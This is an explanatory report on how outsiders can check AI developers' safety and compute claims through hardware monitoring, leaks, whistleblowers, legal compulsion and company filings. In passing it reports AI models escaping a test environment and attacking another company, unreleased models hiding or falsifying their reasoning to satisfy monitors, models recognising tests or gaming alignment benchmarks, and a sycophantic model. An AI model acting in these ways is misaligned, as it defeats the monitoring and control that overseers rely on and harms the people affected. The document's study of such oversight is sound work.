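The inspectors would then ask for the training records and rerun a few randomly chosen segments to see whether they get approximately the same weights. This is called proof of training, or proof of learning. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent records of training it never did, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries. Both sides would also have to trust the computers used for the check. One solution is a small data center where the inspectors control the machines and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

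Chips could instead sign records as they work, certifying that a model came from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues say a limited version is already available as open-source software. A complete version would also have to recognise weights and data that the developer had disguised.

Lamerton and Roger's search for poisoned conversations suggests that training records could reveal more about a model's aims than a matching hash can. Proof of training would assure auditors that they were searching the data the model was trained on, but they would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

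### Devices attached to the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people. With attached devices, neither side has to trust the AI chip. The devices can also be simple enough for both sides to inspect, and some would work with chips already in use.

One of these layers uses network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. Tapping all the traffic would require new networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster, but they would still have to decide whether the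 declared work followed the rules.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead of recording them. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the data center but would not need to see the developer's code.

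The other layer of attached devices uses sensors to measure physical signals such as power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested one by recording a GPU's current for 23.4 hours. The method learns the current patterns of declared work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one false alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate.

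According to the paper, outsiders can measure such signals without the operator's cooperation, but this applies only once the sensor is in place. The method also needs recordings of the declared work, which an operator could falsify or leave incomplete. If a developer refuses inspections, a government or the developer's chip supplier would have to require both the sensor and the recordings.

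## Leaked documents and insiders

The people who build a model know whether the company tested it properly, who objected to releasing it and how management responded. Outsiders can't learn this by monitoring chips or electricity use, so when a developer refuses to cooperate, they rely mainly on leaked documents and staff who talk.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public and regulators to find out whether companies follow their voluntary safety standards. They are also vital for spotting dangers from models that a company uses only internally. Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over documents, but they need to know what to ask for, and insiders often tell them.

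In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Querying the released models would not have revealed this. *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases compiled by AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, adds that the evaluator METR corroborated the account.

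Inside information gets out in several ways. In an accidental exposure, the company leaves material where others can find it. In a leak to the press, someone gives documents to a journalist without permission. In a protected report, a whistleblower tells someone, usually a manager or a public authority, and the law forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower for it. In an anonymous interview, someone tells what they know to a journalist who keeps their name secret.

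### Anthropic's unsecured files

In March 2026, anyone with some technical knowledge could download unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website, because the system made every uploaded file public unless staff marked it private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system contained close to 3,000 such files. Some of them described an unreleased model as the most capable that Anthropic had trained.

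These files were easy to authenticate because they came from Anthropic's own system. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review them, then contacted Anthropic. The company blamed "human error" and blocked access to them. It said the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. But it confirmed that it was testing the new model with early customers and called it a "step change" in capabilities.

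The exposure would refute a claim that Anthropic's best model in March was publicly available. It is much weaker evidence of how capable the new model was, because a draft announcement is the developer's own claim. Nobody had picked out the files to make a point, which is an advantage over most leaks. But staff had uploaded them for the website, and many were old images, banners and logos, so outsiders learned little about how Anthropic was testing the model or protecting its weights.

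### Emails to OpenAI's executives

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) draws on messages that the newspaper's reporters saw. According to Business Standard's reprint, the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

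Emails can be easier to authenticate than memos. Many mail servers add a digital signature to the messages they send, so someone with the original file can check whether the text has changed. A journalist who has only seen a message on a screen can't do this, and has to compare it with other copies and question the people who sent and received it. Readers have to trust that the newspaper did this well.

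If the emails are genuine, they disprove any claim that OpenAI's leaders had no warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word, but later events suggest that they were right to worry. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted deliberately leaving safeguards off during the test that led to the attack. OpenAI's report also showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. These findings don't prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

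AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes similar warnings. It cites five people familiar with the matter, who said some staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of the five may also have talked to The New York Times, so readers can't count the two reports as fully independent.

### Accounts of safety work at xAI

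*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, February 2026) reported that the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. For the investigation, the Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

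The article has stronger evidence for some statements than for others. The Post had a copy of a waiver that asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing material, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The number of safety staff came from two people, who could easily have counted their colleagues, and xAI could have corrected the number if it was wrong. xAI also advertised new safety jobs after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. This is consistent with a small team, but companies with large teams hire too.

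The figure counts against any claim that xAI was working hard to prevent serious misuse in 2025. It doesn't show how good the team's work was, or whether people elsewhere in the company also worked on safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That accusation is even harder to use, because it is too vague to check in the way one could check a list of staff. Musk instead attributed some of the departures from xAI to a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

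Whistleblower laws rarely protect someone who talks to a newspaper, but they may protect someone who complains to a manager. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. He sued in a California court in June 2026. His warnings included the risk that Grok could spread discrimination or information tied to weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). xAI and its parent company SpaceX had not responded when Tech Digest published *xAI engineer sues company over alleged retaliation for AI safety concerns*.

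A named plaintiff's claims are easier to check than an anonymous source's. xAI has records of what Kim worked on and what he wrote to his managers, and its lawyers can question him under oath. But a lawsuit begins with one side's account, and Kim is seeking damages. Until a court has examined the evidence, outsiders know only that a former engineer was willing to make the accusation under his own name. That is some evidence for the accusation, because he could lose the case and his reputation if it is false.

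### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

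A journalist who interviews an anonymous source knows who the source is and can check where they work, but readers can't. Readers have to judge by the number of sources, how much those sources were in a position to know, and whether anything public supports them. The article's two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, so it is good evidence that the companies are having that dispute. It is weaker evidence that the models can't be controlled, because people "familiar" with a debate may not have tested a model, and some of the sources work outside the companies. If 20 people repeat what one test team told them, their accounts are only slightly stronger evidence than the team's own.

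Public evidence supports part of what the insiders said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These results show that both companies have very capable unreleased models, but not whether the companies can control them.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed the sources' account or confirmed that the models escape control in tests.

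The public can learn more from a named witness. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he would testify before the city council alongside representatives of large AI companies. Council members can ask him what he saw and what he only fears, and companies can answer him directly. However, a prediction about future AI, even from a former employee, is not evidence that a company broke a particular promise.

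### How inside evidence can mislead

Insiders choose what outsiders see, and journalists then choose what to publish. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, has a list of anonymous disclosures that covers 16 safety cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Most concern OpenAI or xAI, one concerns Anthropic, and none concerns Google or a Chinese developer. The list can't show which companies are safest, because OpenAI and xAI may have behaved worse than the others, but their staff may also have been more willing to talk, or reporters more interested in them. AIWI says in its *Case Studies* that it did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

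A genuine document can mislead if context is missing. For example, a leaked email might show an executive rejecting a safety measure, but not that the same executive approved a better one an hour later. Leaks also go out of date. The Post's figure of two or three people describes xAI's team in 2025, and the company was hiring by the time the article appeared. A claim about the team's size in December 2026 would need new evidence.

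A source's motive matters more for testimony than for documents. A dismissed employee may exaggerate, and someone with shares in the company may play down its problems, but an authentic email has the same text no matter who leaks it or why. A hostile source can still leave out the reply to that email. A journalist can partly guard against this by asking for the whole exchange and giving the company time to respond.

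Forgery is a growing problem because a language model can imitate a company memo. The most convincing authentication usually comes from the company itself. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta confirmed the document's existence and revised it. A company has little reason to confirm a damaging forgery. A denial is weaker evidence because the company would also have reason to deny a genuine document.

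A leaked internal evaluation has the same limits as a published one. A perfect score sets the same bound on the model's failure rate either way, and the model may have recognised the test. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, quoted by Gioino, says recent incidents suggest that the tests labs publish may not reflect how they use their models. Leaked tests may be no more realistic than published ones.

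A leaked document is often better evidence about the developer than about the model. Suppose a company announces that it found no signs of sabotage by its model, and a leaked report shows that its testers found several. The report refutes the announcement even if the tests were badly designed. But a leaked report that shows no sabotage doesn't prove that the model is aligned, because the model may have a hidden aim that the company's researchers haven't discovered.

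### Laws, contracts and company hotlines

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but not those who give the same information to a newspaper.

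California's law also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the company skipped a promised test may therefore have no protection under it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Transformer notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for protected disclosures. Congress could weaken the law further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to override state AI laws for three years.

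Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Later that year, Transformer wrote that it was unlikely to pass soon. Congress had not passed such protections by August 2026, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged it to expand the proposals. The paper explains that general whistleblower laws are not enough because they protect people who report a violation of the law, and many of the risks that AI staff worry about are not illegal. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that even a law covering dangers to public health might miss unusual risks, such as AI systems that are too good at persuading people.

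A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act. American and European law would do little to help an employee of a developer in China, where outsiders have the fewest other ways to check safety claims.

Contracts can silence people even when the law would allow them to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues report that he refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they complained that broad confidentiality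 agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. In reply, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Most of the named whistleblowers whom AIWI studied had reported internally before going to regulators or the public. A good internal channel can therefore fix a problem early, but if the channel fails, outsiders may hear about the problem late or never. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Anonymity doesn't fully protect a leaker. The Information, citing one anonymous source, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

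### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

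The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the three researchers wrote in a public letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had made other staff afraid to disagree openly about safety.

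The public can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. METR knows what Korbak told it but may not know which internal rules applied. Outsiders could judge OpenAI's account better if the company published the relevant rules and described the disputed messages without revealing their sensitive content.

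OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. It fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly, according to its official explanation, for leaking information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that a memo about security was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports no known denial of his account. The two disputes could make other employees more careful about what they share, even if OpenAI was right both times, but they don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent.

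### When nobody leaks

A lack of leaks is reassuring only if many people would know about a problem and could risk talking about it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer secretly skipped a test it had promised. If it did, n employees know, and each has a probability p of revealing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reveals it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The table uses Bayes' rule to update the 30% estimate after a year without a leak, assuming that nobody would leak a false story.

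| Employees who know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 82% | 26% |

If 200 employees know and are fairly willing to talk, a year in which none of them speaks out almost removes the suspicion. If only five know, or if speaking is so risky that each of the 200 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it, the suspicion hardly changes. In practice, employees' decisions are linked because they have similar contracts and watch what happens to colleagues. One dismissal can therefore discourage all of them at once and make their silence even weaker evidence.

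## Subpoenas, disclosure laws and company filings

Leaks depend on an insider willing to take a risk, but the law can compel a developer to disclose documents without an insider's help. The developer still does not agree to a check, but refusing is worse for it than complying because it could face a fine, a court order or the loss of a market. Compelled disclosure comes in four forms.

| Form | What triggers it | What it can produce | Who sees the result |
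|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | A law covering every company of a certain kind | The documents the law lists | Everyone |
| Regulator's demand | An investigation | Internal records, testimony, sometimes access to a model | The regulator |
| Court discovery | A lawsuit | Records and testimony relevant to the case | The other side, and the public if the evidence comes out in court |
| Securities filing | A sale of shares to the public | Finances and risks that matter to investors | Everyone |

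Companies write safety frameworks and securities filings for outsiders and word them carefully. Regulators and courts can also get emails and test logs that staff wrote for each other, usually before anyone expected a dispute. These internal records are better evidence of what happened, but the public sees much less of them.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers over models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for failing to answer or for giving a misleading or incomplete answer.

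Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API and to source code, but not to weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled that point in July 2026 and took effect in August. It lets the Commission ask for access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

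These rules address two weaknesses of testing as a customer. The developer must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. The Commission may also appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

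The most serious threat to a company with many European customers may be losing them. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

### California's duty to follow a published plan

California's *SB 53* takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty to implement the framework matters most, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding. Developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The act protects some whistleblowers but does not give the state a right to test a model.

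Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework, according to Fortune (2026). The state attorney general can go to court to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. One such penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold, so the fine alone may not deter a company that expects to earn far more from an early release.

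OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it called for a stronger one. An expert told Fortune that this might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own framework

Anyone can compare a release with the developer's published framework, as the Midas Project did in its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Because SB 53 had made the framework binding, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Neither side disputed that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said so.

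*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had given this reading before the accusation, in the safety report released with the model. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the framework did not look ambiguous, and that OpenAI could have changed it before the release.

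Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown this in proxy tests (tests of related abilities), and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Like any failed test, the proxy results set only a lower bound on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

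The public documents give reason to question whether OpenAI complied, but they do not prove a violation. Drafts of the framework and the advisory group's records could show how OpenAI understood its own rule before the release. The attorney general's office could seek that evidence, but it would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The FTC's demands and the lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a general consumer protection power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it used this power to send Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before suing anyone. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

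Each FTC demand for documents ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With both the marketing and the incident records, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what it knew. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

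OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The public therefore knows roughly what the agency asked for, but not what the companies handed over.

Private plaintiffs and states can get internal records by suing. During the discovery stage of an American civil case, each side can make the other produce relevant documents and answer questions under oath. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes suits alleging that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with users. Anyone with access to GPT-4o could test whether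 it flatters people, but the plaintiffs need internal messages or witnesses to find out whether anyone at OpenAI warned of this before the release.

A complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also depends on what OpenAI knew. The state accuses the company of acting "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" and wants to hold Altman personally liable. These are still accusations, and discovery may never make public what the company knew, because a judge can seal sensitive documents and the two sides can settle before a trial.

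### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on a form called an S-1, that describes its business and its risks. Investors can sue if it contains a false or misleading claim about something important. A claim in an S-1 is therefore stronger evidence than the same claim in a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong, so a warning in an S-1 is weak evidence that the problem has occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of Anthropic's filing to be repetitive boilerplate and thought it played down the dangers of AI.

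Changes between versions of a filing can reveal more. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and again on November 10. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. In the November 2 amendment, it added that this had already happened.

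The November versions also changed what Anthropic said about a threshold in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

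That sentence refutes any later claim that Anthropic remains below its own threshold. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about the company's overall pace. Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who read only those would have missed the change.

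The filing doesn't show when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In its public risk report in August, the company had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which also saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. At that rate, two years of progress takes about six days longer than the 12 months it takes at a factor of 2. The public wording was accurate but hid how close the company was to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic had written in the private version that a factor above 2 seemed plausible.

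METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low then. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

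Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement because they lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Zinner points out that the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which are the basis for the November 10 decision. Publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

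The admission also harmed Anthropic less than one might expect. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to use AI to build better AI, so investors may welcome news that progress is speeding up. Still, outsiders now have a date from which to ask whether Anthropic is taking the steps its policy sets out for this stage, such as recording critical development work and watching for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

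### Foreign developers, missing records and secret files

A law can compel a developer only if the developer has something to lose where the law applies. The European Commission could threaten to keep a Chinese model off the EU market, but the threat would matter little to a developer with few European customers, and a ban would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. A privately owned developer can avoid filing an S-1 by not selling shares to the public.

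A legal order cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran. If a law required the test, the missing record is evidence of a violation. Otherwise, investigators can question staff about what they knew, or run the test themselves if they have the model. A new test could show that the model was dangerous when the company released it, but not that the company knew this at the time.

Some developers may comply only on paper. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and to be honest about it. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" commits a developer to almost nothing, so keeping it is little evidence of safety. A dishonest developer might also give a regulator a different model from the one it sells. Because the Commission has the right to examine the hosting infrastructure, its experts could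 check for this by comparing the hash of the model they test with the hash of the one serving customers.

Even when a regulator gets the evidence it needs, outsiders may be unable to check its conclusions. The Commission must protect business secrets, and its outside experts must keep what they see confidential. A regulator may also have political motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. If the FTC published a finding against Anthropic without the supporting documents, readers would have no good way to tell whether the scrutiny had been fair.

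The evidence can also arrive long after the model has gone out of use. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a violation, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

### What an order can settle

Legal compulsion works best for checking conduct claims about events that left dated records. Test logs can show whether a company ran a promised test before a release, and emails can show whether its executives received a warning. Both could also help settle the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers. Cloud bills and training logs can similarly settle compute claims. A developer could forge its own records, but investigators can often compare them with copies held by a cloud company or an outside evaluator.

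Ordering a developer to hand over a model is less useful for establishing the model's aims. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, but nobody can yet reliably determine a large model's aims from its weights. Internal documents, whether handed over or leaked, are better evidence of what the developer believed than of the model's aims. If the developer's researchers had reported signs of deception, investigators would have good reason to suspect the model, but they would still have to work out whether the researchers were right.

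## Combining the methods on one developer

A checker would use several kinds of evidence at once. Larkfield, a hypothetical Californian company, sells its model through an API and refuses all audits. It makes five claims: its model refuses to help with biological weapons, its largest training run stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it uses no stronger model internally, it ran every safety test it promised, and its model has no hidden aims.

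### Larkfield's five claims

Testers with ordinary customer accounts can check the claim about biological weapons. A single answer that gives real help refutes it, though it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer would help. Showing that the model gives such help less than once in 100,000 requests would take 300,000 tests without one such answer, by the rule of three. The tests would cost only $3,000 at one cent each, but testers would struggle to write that many requests that differ in more than wording, and Larkfield might close their accounts before they finished. Even if every test were passed, an attacker might find a jailbreak that no tester had thought of.

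The compute claim depends on how many chips Larkfield could have used. If satellite images show enough cooling for 20 MW of computers, Larkfield could run about 14,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each. These would need about seven months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, but only six weeks at full speed with 8-bit numbers, so the images neither prove nor refute the claim. Training logs and cloud bills could come close to settling it if a court or regulator ordered their release, but Larkfield might still have rented chips through a company nobody connects with it.

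Outsiders cannot test models that Larkfield has not released, and its public models may give the wrong impression of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). He writes that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump in ability and otherwise progressed at its usual pace, but that data on its unreleased models showed that progress had sped up.

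The best evidence about Larkfield's internal models would come from its staff. Everyone who works with a stronger model knows it exists, so a year without a leak is more reassuring about hidden models than about a skipped test that only five people know of. But "stronger" is vague, and Larkfield might not count a half-trained successor or a version of its public model without filters. Panda and McKeon, who work on nuclear weapons policy, call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". The claim that Larkfield has no stronger model also goes out of date as soon as it finishes training one.

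The claim about promised tests is the easiest to settle if someone can compel Larkfield to hand over its dated test logs, although Larkfield might have forged them. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Larkfield would have to set up such a system before running the tests, and a company that refuses audits probably wouldn't do so voluntarily.

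The best evidence on the claim about hidden aims is whatever Larkfield's own researchers have found. Their findings or an alarming result from testing through the API could raise suspicion, but no available evidence could confirm the claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that even good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them.

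### When several methods are better than one

Combining methods makes a check stronger when they test the same claim and fail for different reasons. Suppose Larkfield trained a larger model on a secret cluster, and that satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing the cluster, electricity records 40% and chip sales records 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss the cluster is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%.

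But one act of concealment might defeat all three methods. If Larkfield rents the chips through a front company, the images show an ordinary cloud data center, the utility sees a normal load for one, and the sales records list the cloud company as the owner. The table varies how often this kind of concealment defeats all three, while keeping each method's overall chance of success at 50%, 40% or 30%. The last column uses Bayes' rule to show how much suspicion remains for a checker who started at 30% and found nothing.

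| How often one trick defeats all three | Chance that at least one method finds the cluster | Suspicion left after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 79% | 8% |
| 20% of the time | 71% | 11% |
| 40% of the time | 58% | 15% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 18% |

In the bottom row, satellites find the cluster whenever Larkfield hasn't used the trick, so the other two methods add nothing. A checker rarely knows which row applies, so they should report a range. Using more methods also increases the risk of a false alarm. If three independent methods each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them will.

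Wasil and colleagues' layered approach has the same weakness. Larkfield's refusal rules out inspections unless its government orders them, and most chips already sold have no way to report on their use. That leaves five of the ten methods: satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Larkfield could evade the first two by using an old mine with its own generators, and could evade customs data and financial intelligence by using a chain of shell companies, so the five methods are closer to three independent checks.

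Whistleblowers add the most, because neither trick stops the people who run the site from talking. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A smaller hidden cluster is therefore both harder to see from above and less likely to produce a whistleblower, so even these two methods tend to fail in the same cases.

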